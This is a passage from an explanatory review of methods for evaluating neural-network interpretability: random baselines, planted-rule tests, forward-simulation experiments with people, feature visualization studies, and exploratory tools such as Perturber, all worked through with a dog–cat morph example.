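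p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of the 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. No layer of the trained network was significantly better than the random networks on film reviews, and only the middle layers were significantly better at identifying parts of speech.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that its training produced anything relevant. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a word such as "terrible" can reveal a review's sentiment. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the locations of places from the activations of a different language model. They kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words at the start, and randomised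 only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, which is evidence that those layers had learned something about geography.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. To create an alternative, researchers can randomize the whole network, reset a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network. Resetting one block shows whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

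According to the paper, beating a random network is a low bar because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. Its example is a model with two internal units that both copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that names only the first unit reproduces every output, and so does one that names only the second. If a researcher forces the first unit to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that names only the second unit predicts 0. Forcing the second unit to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way, so only an explanation that names both units fits both results. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidate explanations.

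In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data made from known features. Three of them reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On activations from real models, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not be one that training discovered.

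### What carries over to ordinary models

A method that finds a planted rule has shown that it can work, but it may still fail on a model that wasn't designed for the test. Failure can be more informative. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones too, and Zhong and colleagues say the same of tools that can't find a simple rule over ten labelled fields.

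This argument holds only if the planted model is easier for the method being tested. In the handmade network, conflicts between the cancelling features pushed some gradients to exactly zero. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, had an error of 0.175 there, compared with 0.060 on a network trained for the same task. In Pando, the sparse autoencoder features came from a collection made for the original Gemma 2, before Zhong and colleagues trained the rules into the model. The collection may lack features for those rules, so the poor result may not apply to autoencoders trained on the final models.

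Other models with planted properties are unrealistically easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 language models trained on narrow topics with the models they were made from. The differences in activations revealed the training topic even when the models processed unrelated text. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

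Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. Even so, interpretability tools usually found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had built it into the model's original training, and generally harder still in a second model that had learned it from the first model's answers. A tool's score on one planted model may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the tool.

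*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a planted model should show the intended behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and have outputs and activations that look natural. Several of the earlier studies it reviews reported only on the behaviour.

### A planted test for a morph

The dog–cat grid suits a planted test because it varies shape and texture separately. An evaluator could render animals with every combination of shape and coat, then train a network to name the coat, using only the pictures with a full dog's coat or a full cat's coat. Each coat would appear equally often with every shape, from dog to cat, so shape would give no information about the label.

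The evaluator would still have to check what the network learned. Let s be the position on the shape scale and t the position on the texture scale, with 0 for the dog and 1 for the cat. The evaluator would hold t fixed, move s from 0 to 1 and measure C, the contrast between dog and cat from the previous section. If C changes by more than a small amount set in advance, the network is not a valid test. This could easily happen, because changing the shape also changes the shading, stretches the coat's pattern and affects how much of it is visible.

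Suppose the network passes and its contrast is C = 4 − 8t. For an animal with s = 0.5 and t = 0.25, C is 2, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. A complete cat has a contrast of −4, so the correct attribution relative to the cat is 6 for texture and 0 for shape. An explanation that gives 3 to each has the right total but is wrong about the network. At t = 0.5, the network gives dog and cat equal probability, and the correct attribution is 4 for texture and 0 for shape. The evaluator can calculate the correct attribution for every picture in the grid without having to label any of the animals. Because only texture affects the output, the attribution is the same whether the evaluator changes the shape or the texture first.

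Heat maps need a different version of the test because an animal's coat and its shape occupy the same pixels. The evaluator can follow Yang and Kim and train a second network to name the shape. If a method produces the same map for both networks, it doesn't show which property each one uses. Alternatively, the evaluator can put the informative pattern only on the animal's flank, leave the rest of the coat plain, and train a new network on those pictures. If changing the rest of the animal doesn't affect the output, a good map should mark only the flank as important. The evaluator should also run each method on a network with random weights, since a map that looks the same for that network is probably showing the outlines in the picture.

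A network trained on photographs is likely to use both shape and texture, so these tests are easier than the real task. The evaluator could make them more realistic by mixing ordinary photographs into the training data, and then repeat the check on C. Training several networks in different ways to follow the same rule would show how much a method's score depends on the training.

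## Testing whether explanations let people predict the model

An explanation can be correct about a network and still be useless to the reader. To test whether people learn anything from an explanation, researchers often ask them to predict what the model will do, a method called forward simulation.

### How forward simulation works

The experimenter runs the model on a set of inputs and records its outputs. Participants see some of these inputs with explanations, guess each output and find out whether they were right. After this practice, they predict the model's outputs on new inputs, again with explanations. Their score is the share of predictions that match the recorded outputs. A second group does the same task without explanations, and the difference between the groups' scores estimates how much the explanations helped.

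This test compares participants' predictions with the model's own output, so nobody has to know the correct label. If a network classifies a picture halfway along a morph as "cat", then "cat" is the right prediction, even if the participant sees a dog.

Participants may still ignore the explanations and predict that the network will give the label they would. If the network agrees with people on 90% of ordinary photographs, these participants will predict 90% of its outputs on them, and an evaluator without a control group that sees no explanations could wrongly credit the explanations. In the middle of a morph, people's own labels predict the network's outputs less well, so explanations have more room to help.

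The explanation must not reveal the model's answer. If it ends with "so this is a cat", participants can copy the answer without understanding anything about the model.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of explanations and kept everything else the same. They asked 200 people to predict whether an AI would put a curve in class A or class B. The researchers made each curve by adding a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, to one peak (class A) or one valley (class B). The random walk produced bumps of similar size, so participants couldn't tell by eye which one mattered. The classifier was simulated rather than trained, and it always gave the class the researchers had built into the curve, so they knew the correct explanation, as in other tests with planted rules.

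A heatmap marked the stretch of the curve that the classifier had supposedly used. For one group, the heatmap lay on the true peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true peak or valley. They added noise and smoothing in the same way for every group, so the poor heatmaps looked just like the good ones. Even a correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to discover that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5.

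| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

For each comparison between groups, Baer and colleagues asked whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 0.10, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. Between 100% and 85% overlap, accuracy fell by 0.066, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. This result is inconclusive because it fits both no loss and a loss large enough to matter, so it doesn't show that 85% is good enough. Accuracy fell significantly from 100% to 70% and from 100% to 55%. Between 70% and 55%, they detected no further fall and could rule out one of 0.10.

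Baer and colleagues think this pattern suggests a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, but a steady decline would fit nearly as well. Accuracy fell by nearly equal amounts in the first two steps, 0.066 and 0.081, and was then too close to chance to fall much further. People who tossed a coin for all 20 curves would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which is close to the results at 55% overlap. Accuracy may have levelled off only because most participants were already guessing.

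The average for the group with correct heatmaps is misleading because the group was split. Of its 51 members, 23 scored at least 0.8, which would happen about once in 170 attempts by guessing. Many of the others stayed near 0.5. If the 23 had averaged 0.9 and the other 28 had guessed, the mean would have been 0.68, close to the real one, but hardly anyone would have scored near it. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 0.75. So the worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly. The wide spread also helps explain why the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

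Baer and colleagues don't know why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some participants, including six in this group, described only the heatmap when asked what pattern the AI used, so they may never have studied the curve underneath.

Some of the good predictors also gave the wrong rule. Of the 23 who scored at least 0.8 with correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers across the study included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlighted area. People may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Short written answers are also hard to classify, and two coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. But some participants may have relied on a shortcut that worked on these curves and would fail on others.

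In the group with 85% overlap, 17 people named the correct rule, but only eight of them scored at least 0.8. Knowing the rule may help less when the heatmap highlights an area slightly to one side of the relevant feature.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The simulated classifier also never made a mistake, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. With a real network, an explanation can accurately describe a bad reason for its decision. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two kinds of correctness separately.

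Earlier studies reviewed by Baer and colleagues compared real attribution methods on images and found no clear link between computed correctness scores and how well people did. Those methods also differed in appearance and complexity, either of which could have hidden an effect. The new experiment is better evidence that a large loss of correctness harms understanding. It leaves open whether people benefit from the smaller differences in correctness that may exist between attribution methods.

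### Feature visualization, from 2020 to 2023

Researchers have tested feature visualization in a similar way, except that participants predict how strongly a unit inside the network responds to a picture, not the network's final answer.

In the 2020 study by Borowski, participants saw reference images for a unit of Inception-V1 and then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% of the time with photographs that strongly activate the unit. Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%. With only one reference image, it was 65% for a synthesised image and 73% for a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. The new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses, which made the task as easy as possible, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

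A supporter of feature visualization could object that this task misses the method's main advantage. Photographs of dogs usually show eyes and faces together, so they don't reveal which of the two a unit responds to. A synthesised image should contain only what causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a picture. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

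Crowd workers were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with synthesised ones (the paper's abstract gives 68%), a gain of seven or eight percentage points. People can beat 50% without any references because a square over the main object is often the more damaging one. Workers did equally well, at 66% to 67%, with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, even though the task should have favoured synthesised images.

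In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that larger networks were no easier to understand on Borowski's task, even though they might have enough units to give each feature its own. More than 1,900 crowd workers were tested on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time whichever network they saw, though slightly less often for the newest designs than for Inception-V1. Synthesised images were again less helpful than photographs, even for an adversarially trained network, where they worked better than for its standard counterpart.

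The same researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs with activations around the 99th percentile instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthesised images. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most strongly, but not how it responds to more ordinary pictures. Feature visualizations may therefore be of limited use for morphs, because a picture halfway between a dog and a cat might activate a dog-sensitive unit only moderately.

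*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result. The earlier studies had all used a method by Chris Olah and colleagues, which tends to produce noisy images for modern networks. The new method, MACO, treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. It fixes the strengths at their average values in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, so the result looks more natural. In an experiment with 174 people and three networks, participants had to predict the effect of covering a patch of an image. Those who saw MACO images chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw images from Olah's method, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualization.

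This shows that the way researchers synthesise the images matters, and that the earlier disappointing results don't apply to every form of feature visualization. However, Fel and colleagues had no group that saw photographs, so we don't know whether MACO beats photographs, the simple alternative that won in 2020. They also tested only output units, which stand for classes such as "white shark". Once participants recognise a shark in the synthesised image, they can work out that a square over the fin will matter. The word "shark" might have helped them just as much, and an experimenter could test this by giving the control group the class name.

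Good average results also don't establish whether the visualization of a particular unit can be trusted. In their work on the reliability of feature visualizations, Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of predicting a unit's activation from the images that activate it most and least is guaranteed to do better than always guessing halfway between its minimum and maximum. For example, suppose one image activates two units at their maximum of 1, and another activates both at their minimum of 0. The units have identical visualizations, but some photograph may activate the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. A person who knows only the visualizations can guess 0.5 and be wrong by 0.4 for each unit, and any other guess would be further off for one of them.

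They also built networks in which this happens. By adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, they could make a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed something unrelated. They exchanged the visualizations of all the output units in this way, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The proof covers the worst case, so it is consistent with the experiments showing that people can often get something useful from the images. It implies that success on one unit doesn't guarantee success on another. Testing randomly chosen units, as the 2023 study across nine networks did, can show how often the method works, but a user who cares about a particular unit still has to test that unit.

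### Why ratings can't replace performance

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much quicker than measuring how well they can predict the model, but the two methods can give very different results, as a study of language models shows.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 student volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, whether or not they agreed with it. They predicted first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then again after seeing it. This variant, counterfactual simulation, tests whether people can apply an explanation to a changed input.

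With the explanations, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, so it could be due to chance. Participants also saw each case without the explanation before they saw it with one. A second look could have raised both accuracy and confidence, and the study had no group that looked twice without an explanation. Still, confidence rose much more than accuracy, and anyone who had measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped a great deal.

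The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. For questions that added a relevant fact to the original, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82. For questions that changed an assumption, it rose from 0.36 to 0.40, and both of those figures are worse than a coin toss. In one such case, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up asked whether they could if someone gave them the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The explanation discussed the differences between ordinary Oscars and pins, which doesn't help much in predicting the answer once those differences are gone.

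Explanations also sometimes misled people. Hong and Roth describe participants who first predicted correctly, then changed their minds because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

Shymanski and colleagues tested uninformative explanations by having an AI assistant recommend chess moves to people recruited online. One group got no explanations, a second got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Participants then had to find the best moves in new puzzles without help, and scored higher if they used fewer moves and less time.

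| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanations | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanations | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than people who had received empty ones. But the groups' ratings of their satisfaction and of how much the explanations explained did not differ significantly. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have missed the difference in what people had learned.

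The experiment didn't support all of Shymanski and colleagues' predictions. They expected even empty explanations to make people more satisfied than no explanations, but found no significant difference. Useful explanations also did not lead to significantly better test scores than no explanations. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished them, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes, which may have affected the comparison.

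The ratings in the experiment with curves and heatmaps had a similar weakness. Among people whose heatmaps overlapped with the true feature by only 55%, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their average accuracy was close to guessing. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations between ratings and accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly near-zero correlations when they were not. If this holds more widely, ratings are least informative when explanations are poor, and those are the explanations an evaluator most needs to detect.

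Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In Borowski's study, people were more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthesised images. But an evaluator has to measure performance to know whether the two agree. Ratings are still the right measure of whether people like an explanation or would choose to read it.

### Language models as substitutes for participants

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human results.

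Hong and Roth also had two language models act as judges, predicting GPT-4's answers from the same kind of material as the volunteers. On the cases that both had seen, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, matched the human predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, matched them about 57% of the time both with and without explanations, averaged across the seven kinds of follow-up question. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

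The judge could have predicted GPT-4 well despite its low agreement with the volunteers. Without explanations, the volunteers were right 61.4% of the time, so a judge that was always right would have agreed with them on only 61.4% of the cases. But a substitute for human participants has to make the same mistakes they do. If it predicts correctly from an explanation that confuses most readers, its accuracy will overstate how useful the explanation is to people.

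The judges' improvement was also much larger than the volunteers' gain of 0.02. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 for the weaker judge and 0.15 for the stronger one. Much of this came from the scoring, because the judges could say they were unable to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose yes or no.

In one set of results, with step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 and follow-up questions written by GPT-4, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807. The share of questions it was willing to answer rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 0.843 to 0.882. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have risen from 0.693 to 0.850, about half the improvement.

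A language model may still be useful for trying out an experiment before recruiting participants, for example to find questions that are too easy. Before researchers use one to compare explanations, they should check that it ranks the explanations in the same order as people do when both follow the same rules for answering.

### A prediction test for a morph

Forward simulation suits a morph because participants can predict where the network will switch from "dog" to "cat" even if nobody knows where it should. An evaluator could show them the whole series of pictures but reveal the network's answers only for a few near the ends, say at α = 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. One of two groups would also see explanations of those answers. Participants in both groups would mark the picture where they expect the switch, and their error would be the distance from that picture to the actual switch.

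The test needs several series with different switching points, because if the network always switched near the middle, people could do well by marking the middle every time. The evaluator could take the series from the grid of shapes and coats and make the coat change early in some and late in others. Suppose the network goes only by the coat and switches when the coat is halfway to a cat's. In one series, the coat reaches that point at α = 0.3 and the shape reaches its halfway point at 0.7. In another, the order is reversed. The table shows what participants would do if they followed each clue perfectly.

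| What participants go by | Their answers in the two series | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network's answers, so they choose the middle | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A correct explanation, which points to the coat | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 |
| An incorrect explanation, which points to the shape | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 |

An incorrect explanation would make people worse at predicting the network than no explanation would. The experiment with displaced heatmaps could not detect this harm, because every group saw explanations.

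The group without explanations has to receive the same information about the network's output. Some attribution methods produce importance values that add up to the contrast between dog and cat. If they add up to 4.0 at α = 0 and 3.2 at α = 0.1, a participant can continue the line and predict a switch at 0.5 without looking at which features the explanation names. The evaluator should show both groups the contrast so that this isn't mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. A third group could see heat maps that only trace the animal's outline, since a heat map might improve people's predictions just by making them look more carefully.

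The size of the errors depends on how the pictures are numbered, so the evaluator could instead ask participants which of two networks switches its answer first on the same series. If a network switches back and forth, participants can predict its answer for each hidden picture.

The answers would also show which rule people had learned, even if they couldn't describe it accurately. Someone who answers 0.3 and 0.7 is following the coat, and someone who answers 0.7 and 0.3 is following the shape.

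## From interactive exploration to controlled experiments

Sietzen and colleagues built Perturber to help researchers quickly find possible weaknesses in a network. Their collaborators told them that an ordinary robustness experiment takes several hours to set up, whereas someone who moves a slider sees the result at once. But an effect that appears on one 3D dog may not appear on another. Exploratory work can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes a controlled experiment, in which researchers fix the hypothesis beforehand and try it on new cases.

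### What five researchers noticed

Five machine-learning researchers, four PhD students and one postdoc, tried Perturber for the paper. Four of the five used it in video calls of about an hour with two of the tool's developers. After a short demonstration, they explored the tool freely while thinking aloud. The developers asked them to say what they intended and how they expected the network to respond before they made each change. The fifth researcher worked alone and sent a written report.

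Two of the five participants had helped design Perturber, and a third joined the design work after the session. All three co-authored the paper, so their praise for the tool is weak evidence that other researchers would find it useful. Their observations about the networks are easier to trust, because anyone who repeats the same changes should see the same outputs.

The researchers mostly looked for changes that would make a network respond unexpectedly. One described the aim as "How can I break a model?" Three were surprised at how vulnerable the adversarially trained network seemed to zooming and rotation. Two found that it was very sensitive to the background. In the paper's example, the network gave "racer" a probability of 11% when a race car was on grass and 7% when it was on plain green. Both probabilities are low and they differ by only four percentage points, so this example alone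 doesn't establish much.

A researcher expected the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in various artistic styles, to be noticeably more vulnerable to blur than the standard network. On the chosen scene, it wasn't. A single scene can't settle the general question, but because the researcher had stated the expectation first, the result clearly contradicted it.

The paper's own example doesn't quite support another researcher's conclusion that adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to cause a chosen error, affect only the standard network. An attack meant to turn a fire engine into a "badger" lowered the probability of "fire engine" to 0.1% in the standard network and to 6% in the adversarially trained one. The second network's neurons hardly reacted to the attack, but its answer changed.

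The researchers found live changes especially valuable for morphs, because a user can watch where the network's answer changes without knowing where it should. They also liked being able to form hypotheses quickly and test them formally in a more controlled setting. Sietzen and colleagues tested two of the observations this way.

### Two observations tested on another network

For the follow-up tests, Sietzen and colleagues replaced Perturber's network with ResNet-50, testing both a standard and an adversarially trained version. They first used the Background Challenge, a set of photographs in which objects appear on backgrounds chosen to mislead the network. The standard version classified 22.3% correctly and the adversarially trained version 12.3%. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

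Sietzen and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained version is considerably more susceptible to misleading backgrounds than the standard one. But adversarial training often lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the paper doesn't report that accuracy for either version. If the standard version scored 95% on the same objects with their original backgrounds and the adversarially trained version scored 85%, the misleading backgrounds would lower both scores by 72.7 percentage points, and the whole gap between the versions would come from their difference in ordinary accuracy. A fairer comparison would use only objects that both versions classify correctly on their original backgrounds. The published result still shows that adversarial training didn't protect this network, since the adversarially trained version hardly did better than guessing.

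The second test concerned rotation. Sietzen and colleagues took the four 3D objects in Perturber and rendered each from seven horizontal angles between −70° and 70°, at two camera heights and two distances. For each height and distance, they chose the view at −23.3° as the starting view and measured how much the network's output changed at the other angles. Their fluctuation score is:

f = sum over angles y of ‖l* − l_y‖ / s

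Here l* is the list of logits for the ten highest-scoring classes at the starting view, and l_y is the list for the same classes at angle y. The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two lists. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of all the logits at the starting view, makes scores comparable across networks whose logits differ in scale. For example, with only two classes, if the logits fall from 10 and 8 to 7 and 4, the distance is 5. If s is 2, that angle adds 2.5 to the score.

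The adversarially trained version had a considerably higher average score on three of the four objects. If the two versions were equally sensitive and each object were a coin toss, the adversarially trained version would score higher on at least three of the four 31% of the time. The size of the differences makes chance a less likely explanation, but four objects are still few. They also came with the tool, so the test extends the observation to another network but not to new objects. The test didn't cover zooming.

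A high score doesn't mean that the network makes more mistakes. If turning an object lowered every logit by 3, the score would rise even though the probabilities stayed the same. A network that gives the same wrong answer from every angle could have a low score.

Neither test needed human subjects, because each had a reference to compare against. The background test used the original labels, and the rotation test used the network's own response to the starting view. Neither reference works for a morph, since a network that kept responding as it did to the dog would be wrong by the end. Sietzen and colleagues didn't run a follow-up test on morphs.

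### How exploration produces false findings

The more comparisons people make, the more likely they are to find something by chance. If n independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 tests.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often multiple comparisons mislead people who explore data with charts. They made artificial data sets, so they knew which patterns were real, and asked participants to report what they found. More than 60% of the reported insights were false.

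Garg and Wang (2022) describe the design in more detail in a course presentation, *CS 8803-MDS Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*. One data set was about sleep and had ten attributes, such as hours of sleep and stress level. The other was about shopping and had 12. Each had half as many real relationships between attributes as it had attributes, and the rest of the data was noise. Participants reported an average of 5.5 insights each. The researchers used recordings, eye tracking and interviews to identify another 22 comparisons per person that participants had made but not reported, probably because they saw nothing interesting. Someone who reads only the reported insights can't tell how many chances each participant had to mistake noise for a real relationship.

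Statistical tests after the exploration removed most of the false findings. According to Garg and Wang, testing the insights on the same data reduced the share of false discoveries to 11%, still about twice the intended 5%. Testing them on new data reduced it to 4.6%. Correcting for every comparison a participant had made, including unreported ones, reduced it to 6% without new data. The researchers made this correction with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m comparisons from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m. That comparison and all before it count as discoveries. With 28 comparisons, a single real effect would typically need a p-value below about 0.002.

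People may do better when mistakes are penalized and charts show uncertainty. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) asked 180 people to judge which sales regions were profitable on average, using figures from 20 of each region's 200 stores. Each screen showed 12, 16 or 20 regions. Participants won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for marking one that wasn't. One group saw a dot for each store, another saw the average with a 50% confidence interval, and a third saw a curve showing how likely different values of the average were.

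The groups that saw intervals or curves made fewer false discoveries than testing each region separately with no correction would have, while the group that saw dots made more. No group kept false discoveries to the target of 25% of the regions it marked. People also didn't become noticeably stricter as the number of regions rose, so they may have been cautious in general rather than correcting for the number of comparisons. Everyone played for the same points, so the study can't isolate the effect of the incentives.

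These results don't transfer directly to Perturber. A trained classifier normally gives the same output each time it is shown the same picture, so a surprising answer won't disappear on a second look. The main risk is generalising from a few chosen scenes. Suppose two networks are equally robust overall, but on any particular dog each kind of change has a 5% chance of making the first network look much worse. A user who tries 20 unrelated changes on one dog then has a 64% chance of finding at least one weakness that is real for that dog but doesn't hold for dogs in general.

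Perturber offers more than 20 changes and lets users combine them, and its users were looking for failures. Across 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Perturber's changes aren't independent, so that figure is only a rough guide. Agreement between users may not help much, because three people who notice the same weakness on the same built-in dog image have effectively tested only one image.

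A selective search can cause the same problem even when nobody intends to mislead. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, describe how analysts let each result guide the next step and then remember only the path that led to a finding. They also point out that some tasks don't require generalisation. Looking at one picture is enough to find out whether a network misclassifies it, but finding out whether the network relies on animals' coats more than people do requires testing it on pictures of other animals.

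A program can easily render new cases, so an evaluator can test an observation on new 3D animals without reconstructing every slider movement that came before it. A tool could also show how much a probability varies across several dogs and camera angles, which would give users some of the information that participants in the sales experiment got from the intervals.

### Making an observation refutable

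Testing a hypothesis on new cases helps only if the hypothesis rules out some possible results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and striking pictures, and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They still want researchers to use intuition as a source of hypotheses.

One of their cases concerns neurons that respond strongly to a single class. Researchers had found many such neurons, which look like natural building blocks for a classifier. In an earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged this selectivity. The networks still worked largely as well, and some performed better, so the presence of selective neurons didn't mean that the networks needed them.

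Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The hypothesis that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them would reveal little about their importance. A better hypothesis predicts that accuracy will fall if researchers switch the neurons off. The strongest version predicts that the fall will be proportional to each neuron's selectivity and will occur on pictures that contain the relevant feature. It also includes an alternative explanation, that the information is spread across many neurons, and specifies a result that would support it.

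Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, build on the demand for falsifiable claims. They argue that interpreting a model can be a way of evaluating it, because two models with the same test scores may work differently inside, and one may fail where the other doesn't. For interpretation to serve as evaluation, claims about how a model works must be falsifiable, hold up when other researchers repeat the analysis on other inputs, and predict behaviour nobody has yet observed.

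Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training text is a man, and a neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men. Only sentences that mention one without the other can show which. Similarly, a neuron that is active for photographs of cats might respond to the coat or to the outline, and pictures that combine a cat's coat with a dog's outline could show which.

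Lee and colleagues judge that none of the four families of methods they consider, including sparse autoencoders and probes, currently meets all three standards. These are brief judgments, not measurements. If they are right, a claim about a network's internal workings still needs a separate test of what the network does.

Interactive tools can help researchers find hypotheses worth testing that static explanations can hide. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, studied a network that decides whether a face is smiling. Heat maps highlighted mainly the mouth, as most people would expect. When the researchers edited the faces with an image generator, they found that skin colour and make-up could also change the network's answer. A heat map can't easily reveal this because it shows where the network is sensitive, not which changes in colour or shape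 would alter its answer.

Kirchler and colleagues say that a user can verify or falsify a hypothesis by editing the picture, but their own examples suggest that this is too optimistic. Darker skin pushed the network's answer towards "not smiling" on some faces but made no difference on one that it confidently classified as smiling. More make-up made "smiling" more likely on some faces and less likely on another. The edits also changed other features, such as the eyes, which became larger in one picture with darker skin and hair. The tool revealed a possible bias that the heat maps had missed, but measuring it would take many more faces and better control over the edits. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias can persist even in an interactive tool.

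Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but is presented as if it tested hypotheses. They want more exploratory work and more hypothesis testing, with each clearly labeled. They also warn that a routine significance test can't make up for bad experimental design. For a morph, the design has to specify which animals to use, what people will be asked and what result would count against the hypothesis.

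### A controlled experiment on the dog–cat morph

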